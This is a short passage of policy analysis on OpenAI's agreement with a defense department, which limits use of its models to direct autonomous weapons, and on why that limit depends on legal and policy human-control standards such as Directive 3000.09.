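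OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. According to the terms OpenAI published, the department may not use the company's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also relied on keeping its models in the cloud and off the weapons. The contractual limit is only as strong as the legal and policy requirements behind it. The United States reads the law of armed conflict as containing no separate requirement of human control, and the standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the department can redefine by revising the directive.
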